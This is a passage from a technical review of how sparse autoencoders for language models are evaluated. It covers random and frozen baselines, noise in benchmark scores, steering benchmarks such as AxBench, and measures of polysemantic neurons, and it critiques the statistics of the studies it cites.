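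TPP was higher for the random network. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP between models, because the random network's classifiers start from a lower accuracy. This could bias the score in either direction, since a weak classifier has less accuracy to lose, but removing a few latents may disrupt it more easily. Either way, a high TPP score can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned.

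### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and make the SAE partly random. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder gives each latent a direction for rebuilding the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted one or the other:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training.
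- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so that training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents each. In the abstract they report that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The three baselines differ considerably, however:

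| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | – | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The columns come from different SAE designs and L0 values, so figures can be compared only within a column. The soft-frozen decoder produced both the close match on RAVEL and the smallest gap in explained variance.

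A soft-frozen decoder is a weak null baseline because it can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder can also learn. Korznikov and colleagues included this baseline because they had noticed that decoder directions stay near their starting values in ordinary training. It is good evidence that small movements away from random directions are enough for high scores, but not that random directions alone are enough.

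The fully frozen SAEs are closer to a real null baseline, and their results vary by test. They do clearly worse than trained SAEs on RAVEL and explained variance. On sparse probing, the SAE with the frozen decoder ties with the trained SAE, which is less surprising because the test uses only the encoder, which is fully trained in this SAE. The SAE with the frozen encoder scores 0.65, the same as Karvonen and colleagues got on that layer by probing residual stream channels without an SAE. A trained SAE scores only 0.05 higher, so the one-latent test has little room to separate good SAEs from useless ones.

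Korznikov and colleagues measured auto-interpretability on equal numbers of passages that activate a latent and passages that don't. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, which is more than one might expect from random firing patterns but doesn't match the trained SAE.

They also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. However, one recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly common ones. This is direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, although 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than researchers usually assume real models to be when they train SAEs.

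Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, made two more thoroughly damaged versions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One gave each latent another latent's decoder direction, which made the reconstructions nonsense. The other had random weights throughout, with thresholds set to keep L0 the same.

| SAE | Sparse probing, five latents | Auto-interpretability | SCR, N = 10 | TPP, N = 10 | RAVEL disentanglement |
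|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on sparse probing or auto-interpretability scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. A high score on either is therefore no evidence that a latent's direction is right, which matters to anyone who wants to add that direction to a model's activations.

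The SAE with random weights scored lower than the intact SAE on every test. Its auto-interpretability score was 0.694, about the same as the 0.71 a judge would get by always answering "no". The intact SAE's score is only about a quarter of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score. Chanin also counts TPP as having detected the damage, but this evidence is weak because the intact SAE's TPP score of 0.046 varied by 0.029 between runs.

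The scores can usually distinguish a fully trained SAE from one with random weights, which has learned nothing, but they are much worse at distinguishing it from a frozen baseline, in which only some of the parameters are trained.

### How much a score varies by itself

Chanin, who is also one of SAEBench's authors, ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The seed affects choices such as which latents the test samples. Since the SAE never changed, any variation in its score was noise. The fourth column gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

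| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
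| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The minimum reliable difference is how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the calculation is:

2.78 × √2 × 0.021 = 0.083

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The 2.78 is the cut-off for 95% confidence when researchers estimate the noise from only five runs. If one SAE scored 0.10 and another 0.17, the second would look 70% better, but the difference of 0.07 would be too small to rely on. Averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 0.048. Chanin gives a smaller figure for three runs, which is correct only if researchers know the exact standard deviation.

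Relative noise makes tests scored by accuracy look less noisy than they are, because guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, while SCR and TPP scores start near 0. As a share of accuracy above 0.5, the noise in one-latent sparse probing is 0.009/0.222, or about 4%, similar to that of SCR with ten latents. For sae-probes with five latents, it is still below 1%.

RAVEL's noise is very low partly because it averages two scores, cause and isolation. These had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the actual figure was 0.001, so the two must move in opposite directions. When an edit changes the intended attribute more often, it also disturbs the others more often, and the average hardly changes. For researchers who care about only one of the two scores, that score's own standard deviation is the relevant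 measure of noise.

Thresholds from one SAE may not apply to another. In the full results, the standard deviation differs between SAEs by more than the factor of about two that Chanin gives as the upper limit. For SCR with 500 latents removed, it was 0.007 on a Llama SAE and 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE. The minimum reliable difference would be about 0.03 for the Llama SAE and 0.24 for the GPT-2 SAE.

The threshold also accounts only for noise in the test. It can show that two particular SAEs probably differ, but not that one training method is better than another, because retraining the same SAE from a different starting point would also change its score.

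### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them during training. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents, and two were Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested dictionaries so that the earliest latents must give a usable reconstruction on their own. Sparse probing, auto-interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement scores improved with training. TPP fell in all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR with ten latents fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over most of the training run, these declines total about 0.09 and 0.05, more than the minimum reliable difference of 0.031.

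Chanin concludes that the two scores are faulty because they imply that training makes an SAE worse. However, the scores fall from their values at early checkpoints, and an untrained SAE with random weights scores about zero on both tests. Training may also improve an SAE's reconstruction while spreading a concept over more latents. In that case, removing a fixed number of latents would delete less of the concept, and a lower score would be accurate. To settle this, researchers need data for which they know the right answer.

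### Checking scores against known features

Chanin therefore used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them, in five designs and at seven levels of L0. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so it could learn at most the most common quarter of the features. Chanin measured the SAEs' true quality in two ways. The first pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The second, an F1 score, measures how accurately latents fire when the matching features are present. The table gives the rank correlation of each test score with the two measures, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

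| Test | Correct directions | Correct firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combined features | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Even when the true features are known, whether some tests pass depends on how researchers summarise accuracy. As L0 rises, latents' directions stay accurate, but their firing becomes less accurate because they start to fire when they shouldn't. Chanin accepts a test if it tracks either measure. TPP with 500 latents would pass by that rule, but its score correlated even more strongly with correct directions (+0.71) on tasks involving features that the SAEs were too small to learn, where it should have been unrelated to quality.

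On SCR, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions and true activations scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when ten latents were removed. This is probably because a perfect SAE holds the unwanted concept in one or two latents, so the test has to delete at least eight others. That would also explain why the correlation turns negative as N grows, since removing hundreds of latents does the most unnecessary damage to SAEs that keep concepts separate.

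SCR does much better at small N, and its correlation with correct directions stayed positive up to N = 20. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results and said 500 was more than a person could reasonably analyze. Chanin's stronger objection is that SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across artificial datasets with different statistics. But each dataset had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items can change a lot by chance.

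Sparse probing did best, but most trained SAEs scored above 0.99 when probed for single features using 16 latents, even though the accuracy of their directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can identify poor SAEs but can hardly tell good ones apart. Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check either against known features.

### Ranking similar autoencoders

Researchers who develop SAEs mostly compare small changes to one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, with three training runs for each. Rankings by different scores had an average correlation of 0.44 across the four very different SAEs from the earlier experiment, but only 0.08 across these similar ones, where the ranking by one score barely predicted the ranking by another. Even two versions of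 the same score, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, gave rankings with a correlation of −0.4.

If the four SAE variants were equally good, every ranking would be noise and a low correlation would be unavoidable. The rankings probably are noise for many of the scores. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs, and random rankings would produce about 13 such scores. The choice of variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven scores, a level that noise alone would almost never reach. Four of the seven were basic measures from SAEBench, such as reconstruction error. The others were sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement.

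Not all of the disagreement is noise. In all three runs, the variant with one nested size per step had the lowest reconstruction error, while the variant with two had the highest sae-probes score with five latents. The two scores measure different qualities, so the better variant depends on whether a researcher wants accurate reconstructions or latents that match labelled concepts.

### Which comparisons the scores support

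Chanin recommends reporting fidelity metrics, both versions of sparse probing, RAVEL disentanglement and auto-interpretability, and avoiding SCR and TPP. This is reasonable as a general rule, but a score that works for one comparison can fail for another:

| Comparison | Useful scores | Scores to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| A trained SAE and one with random weights | Sparse probing, auto-interpretability, SCR with small N, RAVEL | TPP with small N, which is too noisy |
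| SAEs from a trained and a random language model | Sparse probing, or auto-interpretability together with token entropy | Average auto-interpretability alone, TPP |
| Intact and wrong decoder directions | RAVEL, fidelity metrics | Sparse probing, auto-interpretability |
| Very different SAE designs | sae-probes, RAVEL | TPP, SCR with large N |
| Small changes to one design | sae-probes with one or five latents and RAVEL, over several training runs | Any score from a single run |

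Auto-interpretability is less useful for comparing SAEs than its low noise suggests. Among Chanin's four very different SAEs, the spread between designs was 1.8 times the variation between checkpoints of the same SAE, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 times for sae-probes. Running the test more times would not help much, because the SAEs' average scores are too close together.

The audit also affects one of SAEBench's main findings. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but separate concepts much better. They based this on five tests, two of which were SCR and TPP. The other three were sparse probing, RAVEL and a test for feature absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S, for example, fails to fire on some of them because other latents fire instead. These three still support the finding, although Chanin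 did not audit the absorption test.

The size of the advantage is less certain. In Chanin's training runs, SCR with 20 latents fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens in the BatchTopK SAEs but hardly changed in the Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents. The measured gap between the two designs therefore depends partly on training length. The advantage on SCR also disappeared when Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on Pythia-160M. They attribute this to the smaller model representing the concepts in the test less well.

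## Whether sparse autoencoder features can steer a model

Researchers also judge SAEs by how well their latents can steer a model, which means amplifying one latent while the model writes so that the text turns to that latent's concept. In a famous demonstration, researchers at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Later studies disagree on whether latents are good for steering in general, largely because they average over different sets of latents.

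### A benchmark with three ratings

The simplest method adds the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream:

steered activation = activation + strength × m × v

Here v is the direction and m is the latent's largest recorded activation. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this method with other ways of steering Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. At each of two layers per model, they took 500 concepts from descriptions that language models had written for the latents of public SAEs. For each concept, they gave the model ten everyday instructions and tried 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept and the other five to score it.

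A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Two replies that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, collected with the same ratings show the effect:

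| Instruction and steered reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for "good evening" in French, the model answers "Bonsoir" and warns against alcohol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model describes Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The harmonic mean suits the purpose, since a model that can talk only about China is not much use. But it also means that one mistaken zero reduces the whole score to zero. When a latent labelled "cavalry" turned a chicken that was ready to eat into a horse, the judge gave 0 for the concept, so the reply scored 0. With a 1 for the concept, it would have scored 1. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the AxBench judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of five people, whose own ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another. The judge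 is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people don't agree closely on this task.

Averaged over the four layers, SAE latents scored 0.165 out of 2. Putting the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. DiffMean, which steers with the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept, scored 0.239. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, although a linear probe and principal component analysis, which are also simple, scored about 0.10. DiffMean's lead depends on the layer. At layer 31 of the larger model, it scored 0.158 against 0.140 for SAE latents and won only 52.2% of the comparisons on individual concepts, counting ties as half a win.

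The concepts put SAEs at a disadvantage. If a latent's description is wrong, steering with that latent produces the wrong topic, whereas DiffMean learns its direction from examples written to fit the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result. They tried to correct for this by choosing, for each concept, the latent that best distinguished training texts containing the concept from those without it, but the average score fell slightly, to 0.157.

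### Latents that respond and latents that promote

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) suggested that this failure occurs because a latent can detect a concept without making the model write about it. They listed the 20 tokens whose logits each latent's direction should raise most, and computed two scores from each list.

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on the list.
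- The output score measures how far amplifying the latent promotes the list. They amplify it strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest.

output score = change in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

For a token near the top of the ranking, this is almost exactly the rise in its probability.

In samples of 100 latents per layer, those in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Late layers showed the reverse pattern, and few latents in any layer scored high on both. One latent at layer 8 of the smaller model fired on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a latent at layer 22, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

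Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often listed tokens appeared in steered text. When they kept only latents with output scores above 0.9, the count rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same size showed no real gain. This test is partly circular, because the filter and the count use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a better test, because its ratings depend on the written description, which the output score does not use.

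### How much of the gain comes from the filter

The table shows the AxBench results for the 9-billion-parameter model. ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it.

| Method | Source | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
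| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, all latents | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, comparing their scores after filtering out some latents with the original SAE scores. But their own replication scored higher than the original even without filtering. Compared with that replication, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, the unfiltered replication already accounted for three quarters of the total gain.

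They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the higher starting point. They also used a different judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged in a different order. Wu and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each reply, whereas Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test replies and then took the harmonic mean of the averages. An invented pair of replies shows what this can do:

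| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reply 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the ratings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

Neither reply includes the concept while following the instruction, so the average of their scores is 0. Averaging each rating across the replies before combining the ratings into a score gives 1.2. This method can never give a lower score than scoring each reply first and then averaging. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which uses the same kind of judge, specifies that it combines the ratings separately for each reply so that a zero still counts.

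The comparison with other methods is weaker still. Those methods' scores come from the original benchmark, with its judge, its order of averaging and all 500 concepts, while the filtered SAE score covers only the concepts that passed. At layer 31, even the replication with unfiltered SAEs scored more than twice as high as DiffMean, which suggests that the change in procedure alone could reverse the original ranking. Arad and colleagues say that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA. Compared with ReFT-r1, which scored higher, it would be 87%.

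Better evidence for the filter comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, who trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared filtered and unfiltered latents under one procedure:

| Latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

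The last row is their own method, which looks for latents that most change how sharply the model's predictions favour its top tokens. They sorted latents into tiers by the size of this change, tested how well each tier steered the model, and kept the best tier for each SAE. Part of the method's advantage may therefore come from choosing latents by their steering performance, which the method was meant to predict.

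The reported average gain over the output score is 52.52%, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. The difference might come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs, because an SAE with a very low starting score can have a huge percentage gain.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that SAEs with higher auto-interpretability scores steered somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.30. They say the link disappears once they select the best latents. But the correlation they give for this, −0.07, is between an SAE's interpretability score and its percentage gain from selection, not its steering score after selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the two correlations are not comparable.

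### New labels and a strength for each latent

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the selection. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched latents to the tags on which the latents fired most reliably, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They then tested strengths separately for each latent, chose the best strength using part of the latent's 20 replies, and scored it on the rest.

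With labels from several of the sites, the latents scored about as high as LoRA had in the original benchmark. They beat DiffMean's published scores, which supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they still scored below prompting. The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

Choosing a separate strength for each latent can't explain much of the improvement, because Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept and steering method in the original benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen believed that it had used one strength for all latents. Their way of intervening can't explain much of the improvement either. They fixed the latent's value instead of adding to the activation, and fixing the value had scored worse on average in the original benchmark, at 0.088 against 0.165 for adding.

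The choice of latents and labels is a more likely explanation. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The selected latents still steered better than random ones when their old machine-written labels were restored, which suggests that the matching improves the choice of latents and not only their labels.

The new labels also seem easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reran only one other method, prompting, and its scores clearly improved too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier for the model to interpret than a long description. LoRA and DiffMean might also have improved with the new labels. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed, so much of the remaining difference in the overall score must come from the damage steering does to fluency or instruction following.

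### The score against the share of latents kept

An average over the latents that pass a filter doesn't show how many were removed. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (September 2026) showed this by plotting the steering score against the share of 500 concept-latent pairs that a filter keeps. The area under the curve summarises the filter's performance across all levels of strictness. They compared the output score with their own filter, in which a language model reads descriptions of what activates a latent and what it promotes, then judges how likely the latent is to steer well. The comparison used the same steered replies and ratings for both filters, with replies from layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

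The area with Liu and colleagues' filter was 23.2% larger than with no filter and 30.5% larger than with the output score, so filtering by output score gave an area about 6% smaller than not filtering. They found that latents with high output scores in this model often failed to keep the text fluent and relevant to the instruction.

They don't think this refutes the results on the larger model, because the judge, the instructions and the rule for choosing a strength also differed. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Wang, Hu and colleagues found a large gain from the output score on a model of the same size, using layer 12 and their own SAEs. The value of the filter seems to depend on the layer or the SAE.

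The study also helps explain the high unfiltered scores on the larger model. Using the official AxBench code, Liu and colleagues got an unfiltered score of 0.140, close to the 0.151 in the original benchmark for that model and layer. The benchmark is therefore fairly repeatable when the procedure stays the same, so a jump from 0.140 to 0.387 is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A better sample or a different question

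Suppose that 20 of 100 concepts have a latent that scores 0.8 and the other 80 have one that scores 0.05. The average is 0.2, and a filter that removes exactly the 80 low-scoring latents raises it to 0.8. Both figures are correct, and testing more concepts would not make them converge. The 0.8 is the relevant figure for whether SAEs contain good steering directions. But someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept has an 80% chance that the filter has removed its latent. If removed concepts count as 0, the filtered SAE scores 0.16, which is lower than the unfiltered 0.2.

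Filtering out latents with low output scores corrects a bad sample if the claim is about what a careful user could do with an SAE. Such a user can avoid latents that barely affect the output, and computing the output score takes one forward pass and doesn't use the benchmark's ratings. But AxBench starts from a concept and compares ways of steering towards it. Removing the concepts on which SAEs do badly changes the question to whether some latents steer well. Wu and colleagues kept the original question when they tried to find a better latent for each concept, and it didn't help. They chose latents by how well they detect the concept, however, so choosing those that best promote it might work better.

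In the original benchmark, every steering method could use its best strength for each concept, but only SAEs have since had their weak concepts removed. A fair test would score all methods on the concepts the filter keeps, or let each method discard the same share of its own weakest directions. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) comes close to the first option by training a separate DiffMean baseline on the concepts each unsupervised method found, since these methods find different features.

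Reporting what a filter leaves out would also help. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which tries to predict how strongly researchers must amplify a latent to change the model's behaviour, also discards latents with little effect on the output. Even with this filter, the share of results that were censored, presumably because no tested strength was enough, ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36.

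## Scores for polysemantic neurons

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how polysemantic a neuron or an SAE latent is. Some scores use its response to every known concept, while others use only the inputs that activate it most. The same neuron can therefore count as monosemantic on one score and polysemantic on another.

### The share of the strongest feature

The most direct score needs a complete list of the features a neuron could respond to, which researchers have only for artificial data. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on inputs built from 512 features of their own design. They switched on one feature at a time at full strength, recorded every neuron's response, and computed:

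share = response to the strongest feature / sum of the positive responses to all features

A neuron that responds to only one feature has a share of 1, while one that responds equally to four has a share of 0.25. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if its share was above 0.999, and they say the exact threshold is arbitrary.

A neuron that responds to dogs with a strength of 1 and to cars with 0.01 has a share of 1/1.01, or 0.990, which fails the cut-off. A neuron passes only if its weaker responses add up to no more than about a thousandth of its strongest one. Many faint responses can also lower the share about as much as a single strong one. The share is 0.66 for a neuron that responds to dogs with 1 and to each of the other 511 features with 0.001, and 0.67 for one that responds to dogs with 1 and to cars with 0.5.

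The share also does not account for how common each feature is. If cars appear 100 times as often as dogs, they cause half of the total activation of the neuron with a share of 0.990.

The cut-off probably had little effect on the counts, because many neurons had a share of almost exactly 1. In one network, 503 features had a single monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons with shares between 0.9 and 0.999, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have added only those four. Networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so a network's loss is a poor predictor of its score.

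### Similarity among the top examples

Nobody has a complete list of features for a real network, so researchers often judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do this for image models. They collect a neuron's top images, crop each one to the relevant part, and pass it through an encoder such as CLIP, a model that gives images with similar content similar vectors. They then compare the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

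clarity = average cosine similarity over all pairs of top examples

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity between the summed vectors of two clusters

An algorithm splits the examples into the two clusters. The invented figures below assume that two images of the same concept have a similarity of 0.9 and two images of different concepts have a similarity of 0.3:

| Top 30 examples | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
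|---|---|---|
| 30 dogs | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 28 dogs, 2 cars | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 15 dogs, 15 cars | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Clarity falls gradually as cars replace dogs among a neuron's examples, but the polysemanticity score jumps as soon as the clustering algorithm puts two stray cars in their own cluster. This happens because cosine similarity ignores the length of the summed vectors, and therefore the size of the clusters. Dreyer and colleagues note that clarity is also low when a neuron represents one very abstract concept whose examples look unrelated, so a low score doesn't always mean that the neuron mixes concepts.

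The neuron that responds to dogs with 1 and to cars with 0.01 would almost certainly have 30 dogs as its top examples, since even a faintly present dog activates it more than any car. It therefore fails the 0.999 cut-off but has a polysemanticity score of about 0.01. This may not matter much, because few people would object to calling it a dog detector.

The neuron that responds to cars with 0.5 is a more serious case, because its top examples can omit a response half as strong as the main one. Its top 30 examples are also all dogs if the dataset contains 30 dog images that activate it above 0.5. A larger dataset is more likely to contain that many, so it increases the bias.

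### An index that depends on the encoder

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combine several kinds of evidence. For each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50, they embed the 50 image patches that activate it most, sort them into two to five clusters, and compute three scores:

- Separation measures how much closer patches are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.
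- Label match measures how well the clusters correspond to the images' class labels.
- Nameability is a cluster's similarity to its best-matching text prompt minus its similarity to the second-best, averaged over clusters.

They compare each score with scores from randomised data, convert the result to a value between 0 and 1, and multiply the three:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = (score − random average) / random standard deviation

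index = separation × label match × nameability

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a neuron at chance on all three has an index of 0.125.

The choice of text encoder strongly affects nameability. When Gupta and Kumar replaced the encoder, the old and new nameability scores for 200 neurons had a rank correlation of about 0.21. One possible reason is that their 1,602 prompts contain only 267 concepts, each in six phrasings. If the two best prompts name the same concept, the difference between them reflects wording rather than whether the cluster is ambiguous. The formula also doesn't require different clusters to have different names, so a neuron with two clusters of dogs can score well.

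The full index is sensitive to the number of patches. The neuron ranking from 50 patches had a correlation of 0.21 with the ranking from 10 patches and 0.42 with the ranking from 40. Even 0.42 is low, given that a neuron's top 40 patches are all among its top 50. Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust to reasonable changes but also say that they remain sensitive to the number of patches. They acknowledge that top patches can miss polysemanticity at moderate activation levels.

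The random baseline for separation also has a problem. The paper describes it as rotating all of a neuron's patch vectors together, which leaves the distances between patches unchanged and so can't affect how well they cluster. Every neuron should then be near chance on this score. Yet the paper reports that the score distinguishes real neurons from random ones perfectly in the network's last stage, so the actual baseline presumably differs from the one described.

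The paper also tested ten neurons with a high index by replacing the most activating patch in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation, while a patch from another of its clusters lowered it. The paper takes this as evidence that the clusters matter to the neuron. But a neuron that responds to two concepts should respond strongly to both patches, since both come from its top 50. The drop may be due to a mismatch between the new patch and its surroundings.

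### Three answers from the same labels

Known labels avoid the need for an encoder, but researchers still have to choose what to compute from them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 128 known concepts. They ranked each SAE's latents by dominance, meaning a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. They then compared the most dominant quarter of latents with the rest:

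| Score | Dominant quarter compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the best-matching concept | Higher (0.447 against 0.273) |
| Gap between the best and second-best correlation | Significantly lower in 71 of 105 SAEs |
| Containment | Lower (0.085 against 0.104 in the largest SAEs) |

Containment measures whether the concept is present whenever the latent fires, corrected for how common the concept is:

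containment = (share of firings with the concept − frequency of the concept) / (1 − frequency of the concept)

Suppose that dogs appear in 10% of inputs. One latent fires on half of the dog inputs and no others. Another fires on every dog input and on an equal number of inputs without dogs. Their correlations with dogs are similar (0.69 and 0.67), but their containment scores are 1 and 0.44. Correlation falls when a latent misses part of a concept, but containment does not. If a monosemantic latent is one that fires only for a single concept, containment is the better measure. Both groups of latents scored poorly on it, averaging about 0.1.

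For SAEs trained on real language models, Zhang and Wang had a language model describe each latent and then use the description to rank three new examples by how strongly they activate it. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Accuracy averaged 61.8% for the dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others. On two SAEs with larger gaps, of 11.8 and 9.5 percentage points, they also tried a test that requires predicting only whether the latent fires, and the gap disappeared. The ranking test uses more information, but it can give a low score to a latent that represents one concept if its activation strength varies for reasons the description doesn't cover.

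They also tested a composite of three measures that researchers often use to judge an SAE during training: its reconstruction error, its sparsity and its share of dead latents, which hardly ever fire. Across SAE configurations, this composite had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the ranking-test score of the dominant quarter but only 0.36 with the average score of all latents.

The two correlations show that the composite's value depends on which latents go into the average. They don't show whether top examples are enough to judge a latent, because the dominant quarter is a set of whole latents, each scored on examples at high, middle and low activation. They therefore don't support Zhang and Wang's suggestion that the composite is useful to people who care mainly about a feature's strongest activations.

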